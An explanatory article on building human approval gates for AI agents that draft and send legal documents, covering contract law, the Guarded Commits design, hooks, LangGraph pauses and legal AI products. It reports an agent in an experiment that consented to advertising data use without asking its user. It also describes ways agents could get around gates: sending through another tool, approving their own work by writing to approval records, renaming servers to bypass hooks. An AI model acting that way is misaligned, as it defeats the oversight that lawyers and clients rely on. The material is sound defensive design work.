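A lawyer can approve a draft that is legally sound but contains terms the client never agreed to. Suppose a company tells its law firm to offer twelve weeks of severance and go no higher than sixteen. The agent reads both figures in an email and drafts an offer of sixteen. The lawyer checks only for legal problems, finds none, and approves the draft. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes the same mistake in shopping, where a customer who asks an agent for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not a nonrefundable fare. The protocol records the terms that the merchant offered and the agent accepted, and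 it stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. For the separation agreement, the company itself has to approve the offer, because the client decides the terms of a settlement.

The personnel file names a human resources manager, so the agent sends her the agreement for signature. Company policy lets her sign contracts worth up to $25,000, and this one is worth more, so she lacks authority to sign it. If she signs anyway, the company may still have to honour the agreement under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably rely on how a company presents its representative. The company may also ratify the agreement, for example by knowingly paying the severance. But both results depend on evidence about what people knew and did, so the company may have to argue over whether the release is binding, which it wanted to avoid.

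An in-house lawyer with authority to agree to terms and sign for the company could do her part of all four acts at once on a single screen, as long as the screen lists them separately. If outside counsel clicks the same button, the software should not treat that click as the company's consent or signature.

### When an edit cancels the approval

Under ordinary contract law, a reply that changes the terms of an offer is a counteroffer. If the employee alters the agreement and signs it, he has proposed a new contract, which the company can accept or refuse. The lawyer approved wording different from what the employee signed, and the company may have consented to different terms as well.

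The safest rule is that any change to the text cancels the approval. The lawyer can then approve the new version by comparing it with the old one, without rereading every page, unless the edit affects the money, the release, the governing law or a date. The client needs to consent again when the terms of the deal change, but not when the lawyer corrects a spelling mistake.

Deciding that an edit is trivial enough for the agent to approve is itself a legal judgment. Changing "and" to "or", for example, may make a payment due when only one of two conditions is met. A firm could safely automate approval for a few narrow cases, such as updated page numbers, and send all other edits back to the reviewing lawyer.

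Changes also affect the employee's time to decide. Under the federal regulations on age waivers, the 21 days run from the employer's final offer, and a material change restarts them unless the parties have agreed that it won't. If the company raises the severance on day 15 without such an agreement, he gets another 21 days. The software should recalculate the last possible signing date after every edit, because the new date may fall after the jurisdiction approval expires.

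### What makes an electronic signature binding

The U.S. federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), or E-SIGN, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because it is electronic or has an electronic signature. It defines an electronic signature as an electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record, or logically associates with it, and adopts with the intent to sign, so a typed name or a click can be enough.

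E-SIGN removes only the objection that a contract is electronic. A non-compete that is void under California law is still void when signed electronically. E-SIGN also doesn't require anyone to accept electronic documents, and UETA applies only where the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, so Texas and California both have versions of it.

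The button's wording can also affect whether a court enforces the agreement. Troutman Pepper (2021) describes a New Jersey court that refused to enforce an agreement the user had only "acknowledged", and a federal court that enforced one because the employee had also kept working. In *Skuse v. Pfizer* (2020), New Jersey's highest court likewise enforced an arbitration agreement against an employee who had clicked to acknowledge it and stayed in her job. A departing employee won't show assent by continuing to work, so the separation agreement's button should say "I agree".

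A court also needs to know whose signature it is. Under UETA, a signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the company can prove this in any manner, such as by showing how the platform verified the signer. In *Fabian v. Renovate America* (2019), a California appeals court refused to order arbitration because the company hadn't proved that its customer had signed. The contract bore an electronic signature service's stamp, but the company gave no evidence of how the service had verified the signer's identity. The firm should therefore make sure its platform records how each signer proved their identity. The firm should also let the employee save and print the agreement, because under UETA a sender who blocks this can't enforce the record against the employee.

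Both laws use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. E-SIGN protects contracts made with such programs from challenge if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA's official comments provide most of the basis for that attribution by treating an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms.

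So the company probably couldn't escape the Texas version of the separation agreement by arguing that no human at the firm had read it. A gate therefore protects the client more than the law does. It also makes attribution easier to prove, because a lawyer's approval of a specific document is evidence that a person chose to send it.

### Contracts concluded by AI agents

UETA's drafters were writing in 1999 about programs that followed preset instructions, but they foresaw software that could act autonomously and left the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. Recent commentary is fairly cautious about how far the old rules reach. Goodwin's *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2025) expects that users would generally have to honour purchases made by an AI agent they configured, but notes that the drafters had simpler systems in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From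 Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that such agents can "probably" make binding transactions.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, thinks courts shouldn't treat the software as a legal agent. Her article, which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons, and the software isn't a person.

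DeMott nonetheless sees a use for apparent authority when a company holds out a tool to the public and the tool exceeds its instructions. Mik doubts this is necessary, because a user is already responsible for his tools, and an outsider may not see the software as separate from the company. She cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal treated an airline's chatbot as part of its website. On either view, the company in the separation agreement can't rely on instructions to the agent that the employee never saw.

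The other rulings that commentators discuss are less relevant here. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, the court held that a user's permission didn't let an AI shopping agent enter a site whose owner had forbidden it. The ruling is provisional and concerns access, so it doesn't settle whether an agent's purchase would bind the user. For a firm, the lesson is that its client's approval doesn't entitle an agent to log in to the other side's systems.

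Singapore's Court of Appeal came closer in 2020, when it upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs made at about 250 times the market price. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* points out that the court confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, where a judge can ask what the programmer knew. The article contrasts this with a recent experiment on a mock website, where a user asked an AI agent to subscribe to a creator. The agent concluded that it also had to consent to the use of his data for advertising, and did so without checking with him.

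Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* raises the open question of when a person's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to assent to particular terms. A gate before signature largely avoids this question by having a person approve those terms, but it works only if someone can prove what the person saw. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), which is about consumer payments, advises companies to record what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and on what conditions, because a checkbox or voice prompt isn't enough. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that a pending US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require documented, limited and revocable authorisation for the agents it covers.

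### Correcting an agreement after signature

Once both sides have signed, the company needs either the employee's consent to a change or a legal ground for undoing the contract.

UETA gives individuals one such ground. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, and the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it, he can avoid the effect of the mistake. He has to notify the other side promptly, return what he received or destroy it as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The employee might use this rule if he clicked "lump sum" instead of "monthly payments" on a form with no confirmation screen.

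The company can't use the rule for its own agent's mistake. If the agent wrote sixteen weeks instead of twelve, the general law of mistake applies, and a court is much more likely to help the company if the employee knew or had reason to know that the figure was wrong. But an offer of sixteen weeks doesn't look like an obvious error.

A company can pay severance for a defective release and still be sued. In *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998), an employee had signed a release that didn't comply with the federal rules for waiving age discrimination claims, partly because it gave her too little time to consider it. The US Supreme Court let her pursue her claim even though she had kept the severance money. The seven-day period for revoking a valid waiver doesn't help the company either, because only the employee can revoke.

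An error in a draft does more damage when it is repeated. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman on AI agents in commerce. In an interview summarised in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming*, they discuss class actions over errors that agents repeat in thousands of transactions. A firm that sends 200 separation agreements a month with the same defective release has the same problem on a smaller scale. The firm can correct the template with one edit before dispatch, but afterwards it may need 200 new signatures.

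### What a lawyer certifies in a court paper

A lawyer who approves sending the separation agreement out for signature doesn't sign it or make a formal statement to a court. By contrast, the courts' own rules govern how lawyers sign briefs, pleadings and other official court documents, because the U.S. Congress excluded these from E-SIGN's general rule.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper, unless the party has no lawyer. By signing or filing it, or by later arguing for it, the attorney certifies four things to the best of her knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

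- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation
- its denials of fact are warranted by the evidence, or reasonably based on belief or a lack of information

Discovery requests, responses and objections fall under Rule 26(g). By signing one, the attorney certifies after a reasonable inquiry that it follows the rules, has no improper purpose and isn't unreasonably burdensome. For the initial and pretrial disclosures that parties must make without a request, the attorney certifies that they are complete and correct when made. These certifications are hard to reconcile with a privilege or relevance review that an agent has done alone, because someone has to inquire into what the agent left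 out.

An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge acting on their own initiative doesn't have to allow that time. Rule 26(g) has no such period, and the court must impose a sanction if the certification broke the rule without substantial justification.

In practice, these rules require a human to check the draft before it is filed. An agent isn't an attorney of record, and a lawyer can't honestly certify a text she has made no inquiry about. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), the US Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility "personal" and "nondelegable". A later amendment ordinarily makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but the signer is still responsible for her own inquiry.

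Under Rule 5, an electronic filing made through a person's account with their authorisation, and with their name in the signature block, counts as signed by them. So if a lawyer clicks "approve" and an agent then files a document this way, she has signed it. A vaguely labelled button is therefore riskier for electronic filing than in a contract workflow, because she may think she is only approving the wording.

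The rules don't set a number of reviews or require the signing lawyer to do all the work at the end. Under the official 1983 committee notes, what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on the time available and on whether the signer relied on another member of the bar. She can probably build on a colleague's careful citation check from the day before if the text hasn't changed. An AI agent isn't a member of the bar, and its report that the citations are sound doesn't replace a lawyer's inquiry.

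### When this is the only gate

Even if the firm removes the gate after the jurisdiction step, this gate prevents an unauthorised act. It also gives the lawyer a last chance to notice if the agent has offered sixteen weeks or chosen the wrong signatory.

But the gate is much less effective against the original jurisdiction mistake. The draft's Texas non-compete matches both the Texas template and the client's request for a non-compete, and the lawyer has no approved jurisdiction to check it against. The gate catches no more jurisdiction errors than a final review would, because the lawyer reads the same document at the same point.

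Each agreement with an undetected error would also carry a formal approval. The officer who signs the agreement may take that approval as confirmation that a lawyer considered the non-compete under California law, when the lawyer had only approved a draft that didn't mention the issue. A firm that can manage only one gate should still put it here, because sending the draft is the irreversible step. It should then put a page listing the agent's decisions at the front of the draft, as it would for a final review.

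### Which earlier approvals still hold

With both gates in place, the lawyer shouldn't have to repeat all the earlier work. She can rely on a decision if a competent person made it and the facts behind it haven't changed, but she still has to check that the draft follows it.

| Earlier approval | What she may rely on | What needs a fresh look |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict check | The result for the parties searched | Any new party, such as an affiliate added to the release |
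| Jurisdiction | The reasoning about which law governs | The employee's address, provisional assumptions, and the last possible signing date |
| Research plan | The list of legal questions | New terms that raise other questions, such as a share buyback |
| Client's instructions | Terms that the client approved and nobody has changed | The severance, any concessions, and anything the client left to the firm |
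| Earlier review of the wording | Text identical to the approved version | Every edit, and clauses that depend on the edited text |
| Signatory and recipients | Very little | Authority and addresses on the day of dispatch |

Facts that change quickly need the most recent check. Payroll may have paid the bonus or cancelled the payment since the agent drafted the sentence about it. The choice of California law, by contrast, should still be correct after a two-week delay if the employee hasn't moved and no relevant law has changed.

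A earlier approval of the jurisdiction is harder to rely on when an associate gave it and a partner is approving the draft. The partner doesn't need to research choice of law again, but she should read the associate's one-sentence reason. If the only reason is that the contract names Texas, she should reopen the question before the draft goes out.

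## How software enforces an approval gate

A lawyer's approval protects the client only if the agent can't carry on without it. A firm can tell the agent to wait, code a pause into the workflow, or store the signature service's password or access token in a separate component that sends nothing without a valid approval.

### Three strengths of gate

| Gate | What holds the agent back | What it guarantees | How the agreement could still go out |
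|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's own compliance | Nothing, although a good model usually complies | The model overlooks the instruction or mistakes another message for approval |
| Pause coded into the workflow | Ordinary program code | The workflow doesn't start the next step without an answer | The agent uses another tool, such as email |
| Separate component with the credential | The agent has no access of its own to the signature service | The service receives no request without a valid approval record | Somebody gives the agent another route, or tampers with the component or its records |

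An instruction to wait for approval takes a minute to write, but the model judges whether the lawyer has approved. If the client's HR manager emails that "legal is fine with this", the model may treat the email as the lawyer's approval. Instructions are still useful for rules that are hard to code, such as asking the lawyer whenever a personnel file looks out of date.

With a coded pause, the program stops after step 5 and doesn't run step 6 until an answer arrives, however the model interprets the HR manager's email. But the pause controls only that workflow, so an agent that can also use the firm's email could still send the draft to the employee.

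*Guarded Commits*, by Laurent Bindschaedler and three co-authors, explains why enforcing approval in software matters more with agents. Previously, the person who approved a change to a program usually held the login needed to put it into effect, so approval and action went together. Now an agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change on another screen. Similarly, a lawyer who emails an agreement from her own account approves and sends it in one act, but an agent with access to her mailbox can send it without her approval.

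A separate component closes that gap if it alone holds the credential. The paper describes three ways to arrange this, which a firm can combine. The system can issue a short-lived access token that works only for one document and one action. It can block the agent's network access to the signature service except through the component. Or it can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't read the credential.

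Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates*, a guide for software teams using its coding agent, describes a gate that is stronger than an instruction but doesn't fully separate the agent from the credential. A hook is a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, ask a person or block it. In the guide's example, an insurer is updating its customer portal, and the hook allows releases to the development server. It usually asks the person running the session before a release to the test server, and it blocks any release to the live server unless the release manager has approved a ticket for that exact version. If the script crashes or times out, the release doesn't happen. A law firm's hook could similarly allow an internal memo, ask before an email goes to the client and block an agreement from going to the other side without approval.

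Anthropic describes two ways to get around this gate. An engineer can switch off a hook in the project's own settings, so essential hooks belong in settings that only an administrator controls. The script also recognises servers by name, so someone could bypass it by giving the live server a development server's name. Anthropic therefore advises having the live server check the ticket as well. A law firm's equivalent is to put a check in front of the signature service, and that check would still work if someone had changed the settings on a lawyer's laptop.

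Two other points in the guide apply to any gate. The agent must not be able to write to the approval records, or it could approve its own work. Blocking one tool may also leave another open, since an agent without its web tool may still reach the internet through a typed command.

### Pause and resume

LangGraph is a framework for building agent workflows, and its maker, LangChain, documents how it pauses for a person. A LangGraph workflow consists of nodes, each of which is a piece of code that performs a step. When a node calls the `interrupt` function, the pause works as follows:

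1. LangGraph saves the state of the workflow, such as the facts and the draft so far.
2. It passes the question to the program that will show it to the reviewer.
3. It waits indefinitely.
4. When she answers, that program resumes the workflow with her answer and the same thread ID, the label that identifies the saved state.

LangChain advises keeping the workflow's state in durable storage, such as a database. A law firm needs this because an approval may take days and a server may restart in the meantime. The workflow also has to resume under the same thread ID, since a new one would start an empty workflow and leave the lawyer's matter waiting.

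The main danger comes at the fourth step, because LangGraph reruns the whole node from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. Suppose a node creates a signature request, pauses for approval and then releases the request. After the lawyer approves, the node creates a second request before it reaches the pause again, so the employee could receive two agreements.

LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. An action placed after the pause can still be repeated. If the server fails after the agreement goes out but before the node finishes, a retry sends it again unless the signature service recognises the duplicate.

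A node can also contain several questions, and LangGraph matches the answers to them by order. Suppose the first question is about the governing law and the second is about the signing date. If the code skips the first question when it runs again, it could read "California" as the signing date. Putting each question in its own node avoids this.

LangGraph can check that an answer has the right form, such as a yes or a no, but this check doesn't prove that an authorised lawyer gave the answer.

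Some firms will record approvals in another system, such as the one that stores their documents. LangChain recommends that a resumed workflow look up the decision there, rather than treating the resumption itself as the decision. If the approval is still pending, the workflow should pause again. After a long pause, it should also reread outside facts, such as an employee's address.

### The guarded-commit design

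A paused workflow may leave a log entry that reads "Alice approved". Bindschaedler and colleagues object that this doesn't identify the document she approved, the steps that led to it or the version of the rules that applied. In their design, an approval is a record that software checks at the commit, the moment an action takes effect outside the system.

Each step in a workflow's plan has one of four types. RETRIEVE steps collect material, and VERIFY steps run automated checks. A HUMAN step, also called a barrier, halts the work for a person's decision. An ACT step is an irreversible action outside the system, such as sending the separation agreement. Each barrier specifies the action it protects, the qualifications of the reviewer, the evidence she must see, and whether she may approve, edit or reject.

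Four pieces of software then enforce the plan:

- The validator checks that every path to an ACT crosses the right HUMAN barrier.
- The transaction manager fixes the version of the approval rules and the existing approval records when the run begins.
- The ledger stores each decision with its evidence, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the version of the rules and the time. The software can add entries to the ledger but can't change old ones.
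- The adapter alone holds the credential for the outside action, and it acts only if four conditions hold.

**Path coverage.** The steps that ran must form a path in the validated plan, and that path must include a completed barrier of the type it requires. For example, if an agreement took the path for executives, which requires a partner's approval, an associate's approval on the path for standard agreements doesn't count. The software records which steps ran and never relies on the language model to report them.

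The transaction manager fixes the version of the rules and the set of earlier ledger entries at the start of a run, and the reviewer must base the decision on those. If the firm tightens its rules on Wednesday, the reviewer still applies the old rules to an agreement whose run began on Monday, rather than a mix of old and new. To apply the new rules to that agreement immediately, the firm would have to start a new run.

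The file that the adapter sends must have the same hash as the file in the approval record, so changing even a comma after approval invalidates the approval. If the lawyer edits the draft at the gate, the software applies her edit before it writes the record, which then holds the hashes of the old version, the edit and the result. The adapter may send only the result.

The design lets the system reuse an earlier approval if the rules are the same, the relevant facts match exactly and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. An automated rule may also replace a reviewer, but only if the firm's policy permits it and the specified checks succeed.

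Reusing a decision is risky if the software doesn't compare every fact that matters. Suppose the firm wants to reuse its jurisdiction decision for the next Californian with a Texas contract. If the software compares only the two states and the contract's wording, it will miss that this employee had his own lawyer when he negotiated the Texas clause, which can change the answer. The paper's tests use exact matches instead of a search for similar cases, and any mismatch sends the decision back to a person.

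If any of the four conditions fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the approval is on record but the signature service doesn't respond, the adapter retries with a key computed from the approval record. The key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it to detect repeated requests. If the agreement went out without a record, the workflow blocks further sending to the same target or requests a new review.

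An attacker who takes over the agent can stop the agreement from going out, but can't forge an approval or send the agreement without one. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker takes over the adapter, the ledger, the validator or the transaction manager.

### Tests on code, translations and writing suggestions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial plans with many different branches. They planted three kinds of fault: a missing barrier, a barrier of the wrong kind, and a barrier that covered only some of the paths. The validator rejected every faulty plan and accepted every sound one. The result supports the path-checking method, but the team wrote both the plans and the faults and didn't test whether an agent could get around the adapter.

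The researchers also converted 271,035 public traces of human review into approval records. Most came from Wikipedia, where editors had corrected machine translations. Another 33,056 were reviews of code changes written by AI agents, and 1,447 came from people who accepted, edited or rejected writing suggestions. The software reproduced the recorded hash for all 252,386 traces that included the reviewed text, so existing data can hold enough information to identify what somebody approved. None of the traces contained proof of the reviewers' credentials, which the researchers had to simulate.

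The same traces show what could go wrong with reuse and automated rules. The researchers replayed the past decisions in order and let the software skip a review when it found an exact match or a rule applied. They compared the software's decisions with the human ones.

| Type of work | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the software and the person disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 8.5% | About 1% |
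| Translations | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

One rule caused much of the trouble in the translations. It approved short passages on low-risk subjects if they used the right glossary terms and had a consistent structure. The software and the editor had disagreed in about 63 percent of the extra reviews that this rule skipped. In some of these, the editor had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, which the rule's checks couldn't detect. The disagreements are a warning to a firm that wants to approve short standard agreements automatically, though they don't prove that the translations were wrong.

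The evidence is limited for law firms because none of the three workloads was legal and the researchers didn't compare their design with an existing approval system. The design also allows only one approver per gate, which is awkward for a separation agreement that needs both the lawyer's approval and the client's consent. Bindschaedler and colleagues regard combined approvals as an open problem, partly because the reviewers may not be independent.

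The four conditions also do not test the quality of the decision, so the adapter would accept even a careless approval of Texas law. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a firm gains little from the design if its existing system already preserves the same evidence and checks.

### Both gates in pseudocode

The version below applies the design to the separation agreement. HUMAN, RETRIEVE, VERIFY and ACT have the meanings above, and the unlabelled lines are the agent's ordinary work.

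```
rules = current approval rules, fixed for this run
facts = RETRIEVE(contract, personnel file, payroll records)
options = RETRIEVE(choice-of-law rules for each connected state)

GATE 1: JURISDICTION
  choice = HUMAN(lawyer sees facts, options and proposal)
  if rejected: collect more facts and ask again
  J = save(choice, hash of facts, approver, rules, time)

law = RETRIEVE(provisions that J allows)
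draft = write agreement from facts, law and J
VERIFY(draft against J, client's instructions and template)

GATE 2: DISPATCH
  choice = HUMAN(lawyer sees draft, J, changes and recipients)
  if rejected: return to the step she names
  if edited: apply the edit and VERIFY again
  D = save(hash of final draft, recipients and signing order,
           hash of J, approver, rules, time)

ACT: SEND FOR SIGNATURE (only the adapter can do this)
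  block unless:
    the run followed the plan and passed both gates
    J and D were saved under the fixed rules
    the document and recipients match D
    J is still current and its facts haven't changed
    the client's consent to these terms is on file
    any reused or automated approval is valid
  send with a key computed from D
```

The published design protects irreversible actions, and a statute search isn't one, so a coded pause is probably strong enough for the first gate. If the agent searched too early, the firm would lose a few minutes of computing, and the adapter still wouldn't send an agreement without a jurisdiction record. The firm can reserve the stronger, more expensive protection for the signature service.

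Two of the checks under ACT add to the paper's four conditions. One requires the client's consent, because the lawyer's approval can't substitute for it. The other requires the jurisdiction record to be current, because that record can change even if the draft doesn't.

### When the jurisdiction changes after drafting

Suppose the lawyer approved Texas as the jurisdiction at the first gate, and the agent has finished the draft. At the second gate, she notices the employee's California address and changes the jurisdiction. The draft file hasn't changed, so its hash still matches, and an adapter that checked only the hash would let the file go out.

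To fix this, the software should save each piece of work with hashes of the material it relied on. When the jurisdiction record changes, the software can mark all work that relied on the old version as stale.

| Item | After the change from Texas to California |
|---|---|
| Conflict check | Still valid, since the parties are the same |
| Facts | Still valid, though the lawyer should confirm the address |
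| Choice-of-law search | Still valid if it covered both states |
| Texas jurisdiction record | Replaced, but kept in the ledger |
| State statutes and analysis | Stale |
| Federal provisions | Still valid if the date of the law is the same |
| Draft | Stale as a whole, even if some clauses survive |
| Approval of the draft | Void |
| Client's consent | Needed again if the non-compete goes or the severance changes |
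| Approvals in other matters that reused the Texas decision | Need a new review |

The last row is easy to forget. If the firm has reused the Texas decision for three other employees, it may have made the same mistake three more times. The guarded-commit ledger links each reused approval to the original, so the firm can list the affected matters instead of searching every file.

As with the conditions for reopening the jurisdiction gate, the firm should tie the record only to facts that could change the answer, such as the employee's place of work. Otherwise, correcting a middle name would cancel the approval.

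### Rejection, silence and absence

A rejection should include the step to repeat and the reason. If the lawyer rejects the draft because of a wrong payment date, the agent can return to step 5. If she rejects it because Texas law doesn't apply, the agent has to go back to step 2. An agent that gets only a "no" has to guess what to fix, and may polish the wording of a non-compete that shouldn't be in the draft.

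The firm should also limit how many times the software can redraft rejected work. In an example from Agno's *HumanReview Config*, documentation for another agent framework, the software redrafts a rejected email up to three times. A sensible rule for legal work is to hand the matter to a lawyer after the last attempt.

In the same example, Agno sets the review step to approve the email automatically if nobody answers in time, so the email could be approved without review while the lawyer is in a hearing. With Anthropic's hook, the software denies the action if the agent needs an answer but is running where nobody can give one.

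If the lawyer doesn't respond, the workflow should not send the separation agreement. It can remind the lawyer after a few hours and then notify someone else with authority to approve it. Waiting indefinitely is safe for the signature step, but it could be disastrous for a court filing due at midnight. The software should therefore send an alert early enough for a lawyer to review the document properly before the deadline.

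If the approver is away, her deputy should come from a list the firm drew up in advance. The agent must not be able to edit that list or keep asking different lawyers until one agrees. The approval record should name the deputy, since a record under the absent partner's name would be false. An approver may also leave the firm before her approval is reused. For reused approvals, *Guarded Commits* requires a check that the approver's credentials still meet the rules, and requires that a person decide if they don't.

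### What legal products document

| Product | Documented control | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Legal | Instructions to the agent to stop and ask | Stop in the prompt, unless the firm codes a stronger one |
| CoCounsel | Choices before a task, viewable steps, footnoted results | Set-up choice and review of output |
| Harvey | Files, text and selections that the user supplies | Set-up choice |
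| Mixus | Output held until somebody signs off | Enforced stop, according to the vendor |
| Garfield AI | Client approves each step | Stop before each step, according to the regulator, but with the client as approver |

Claude for Legal is a public collection of legal plugins for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic promises in the overview, *claude-for-legal*, "explicit gates before anything is filed, sent, or relied on". Its *Employment Counsel Plugin* requires explicit confirmation before the agent files, sends or executes anything.

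One of the plugin's skills, Anthropic's *termination-review*, is close to the running example. It is a set of written instructions for reviewing a planned dismissal. The agent first asks where the employee works, which is better than starting with the choice of law in his contract. It then checks for warning signs, such as a recent complaint by the employee, and researches the rules on final pay and releases. If a search finds little, the agent is instructed to stop and let a lawyer decide whether to accept weaker sources.

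The gate comes before the agent clears an employee's dismissal. If the user's profile is marked "Non-lawyer", the agent asks whether an attorney has reviewed the dismissal and supplies a brief to take to one. It proceeds if the user answers yes, but it cannot verify the answer. It does not ask users marked as lawyers. The choice of jurisdiction has no gate, only a note in the memo that the analysis may not apply if the choice of law is in dispute.

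Other skills in the collection follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *demand-draft* has the agent go through a checklist on matters such as privilege and accidental admissions before writing a demand letter, then revise the draft until the user approves. Before the gate clears, *cease-desist* gives non-lawyers a one-page brief for a conversation with an attorney.

These gates are text in the agent's instructions, and a firm can edit or delete them. The plugins have a place for coded hooks, but according to Anthropic's contributor guide, *CLAUDE.md*, most come with an empty hook file. The guide also describes scheduled agents in which only certain helper agents, not the coordinating agent, can write files. This limits the damage the coordinating agent can do, but it doesn't make any agent wait for a lawyer. A firm that wants an enforced stop before signature would have to build it.

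**CoCounsel** is Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. The company's article *Ethical requirements* gives the example of a due diligence review for clauses that apply when a company changes ownership. The lawyer chooses the type of review, the concepts to look for and the documents before the work begins, and afterwards gets results with footnotes that link to the exact passages. These controls are useful, but neither applies during the run. The article also mentions "human-validated checkpoints" in newer agentic products but doesn't describe how one works.

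Thomson Reuters' help page *Draft a demand letter* describes a workflow in which the user enters a summary of the dispute and selects "Start Workflow", and the software then runs three tasks in turn. The user can open the results of each task through "Show Steps", and the page warns that the letter isn't ready to send.

The research tools come closer to a gate. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) reported that users can review the research plan before the software carries it out. Thomson Reuters' *What deep research made possible in legal work and what comes next* describes the next version in similar terms. But "can review" describes an optional step, and a gate would require the review.

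Harvey lets firms build their own workflows. According to Harvey's *Getting Started with the Workflow Builder*, the person building a workflow first adds steps that collect files, text or a choice from a list, and then adds prompts that use those inputs. The lawyer could choose between Texas and California from a list, but she would be choosing before the agent had read the personnel file, so she would already have to know about the conflict.

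Harvey's *Getting Started with Agent Builder* also advises firms to specify the practice area and jurisdiction when they build a workflow. This helps firms get precise answers, but it could repeat the error in the separation agreement. If the firm builds a workflow for "Texas separation agreements" and somebody uses it for the employee in California, the answer to step 2 is already set before the matter begins.

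Mixus, a start-up whose agents work by email, makes the strongest claim of the vendors covered here. A summary of its founder's talk at Stanford CodeX describes "deterministic gates" that stop output from advancing without human sign-off. Some firms that use Mixus require at least one partner to approve work before it goes to a client, and the emails record who approved it.

A partner's emailed approval may not identify which version she approved. In the company's demonstration, an associate asks the agent to cut a no-shop period (during which a start-up may not seek other investors) from 60 days to 30, and the agent sends back new documents. If a partner then replied "looks good", the thread would contain two versions and her reply might not show which one she had read. Including a hash of the approved version in the record would identify it.

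**Garfield AI** is a law firm in England and Wales that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in 2025 as the country's first purely AI-based firm. The SRA stated that the system "will only take a step where the client has approved it". The system also can't propose case law, which removes a common source of invented citations.

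The client approves each step. A builder who is owed £2,000 can confirm that the invoice is right and that he wants to send the claim, but he probably won't notice a legal mistake in it. The firm relies on supervision by lawyers to catch those mistakes. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that co-founder Philip Young was checking every generated document at launch and planned to move to risk-based sampling. Some documents could then go out with the client's approval but without a lawyer having checked them individually. Named solicitors are still accountable for everything the system produces.

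The regulator's statement is better evidence than a vendor's advertising because the SRA examined the firm's processes before authorising it. But the announcement doesn't describe what the software does if a client doesn't approve a step, so readers can't tell from it whether Garfield uses a coded pause or a separate component that holds the credential.

A firm considering one of these products, or a competitor such as LexisNexis's Protégé, can learn more from a short trial than from most product pages. Using a fictional separation agreement and test email addresses, it can first check whether the product asks for approval at all. It can then leave the first request unanswered overnight, add a note to the personnel file claiming that a partner has already approved everything, and, after a real approval, change one word of the draft. After each step, the firm can check whether the product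 sends the agreement without approval for the current draft.

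## How well lawyers review at gates

Since even the strongest software gate will accept a careless approval, its value depends on how well the lawyer reviews.

### What a useful approval requires

An approval is only worth having if the lawyer knows the subject, has the evidence in front of her, has time to read it and can refuse without much trouble.

A tax partner covering for a colleague may not know that California voids most non-competes, so he won't see that the employee's address matters. Research on judges suggests that good reviewers do well partly because they know which facts matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges who did better than an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating conditions.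 The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although it predicted little about misconduct. The sample is small, and knowing which facts matter in one field doesn't transfer to another, since an out-of-state address may decide whether a non-compete is enforceable.

The form of the evidence affects how quickly a lawyer can use it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries and AI highlighting of legal complaints with 206 law students. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30 percent compared with no AI help. A gate could highlight the address in the payroll record, so the lawyer sees the source along with the agent's claim about it.

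Lawyers need to set aside time for approvals. Ten jurisdiction approvals a day at six minutes each take an hour, and a lawyer who hasn't scheduled that hour will do them between calls.

Lawyers may be reluctant to refuse approval even when the screen gives them the option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people completed an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At the jurisdiction gate, approving Texas takes one click. If changing it means filling in a form and telling a partner that the agreement will be late, some lawyers will persuade themselves that Texas is right. The firm can at least make the two states equally easy to select.

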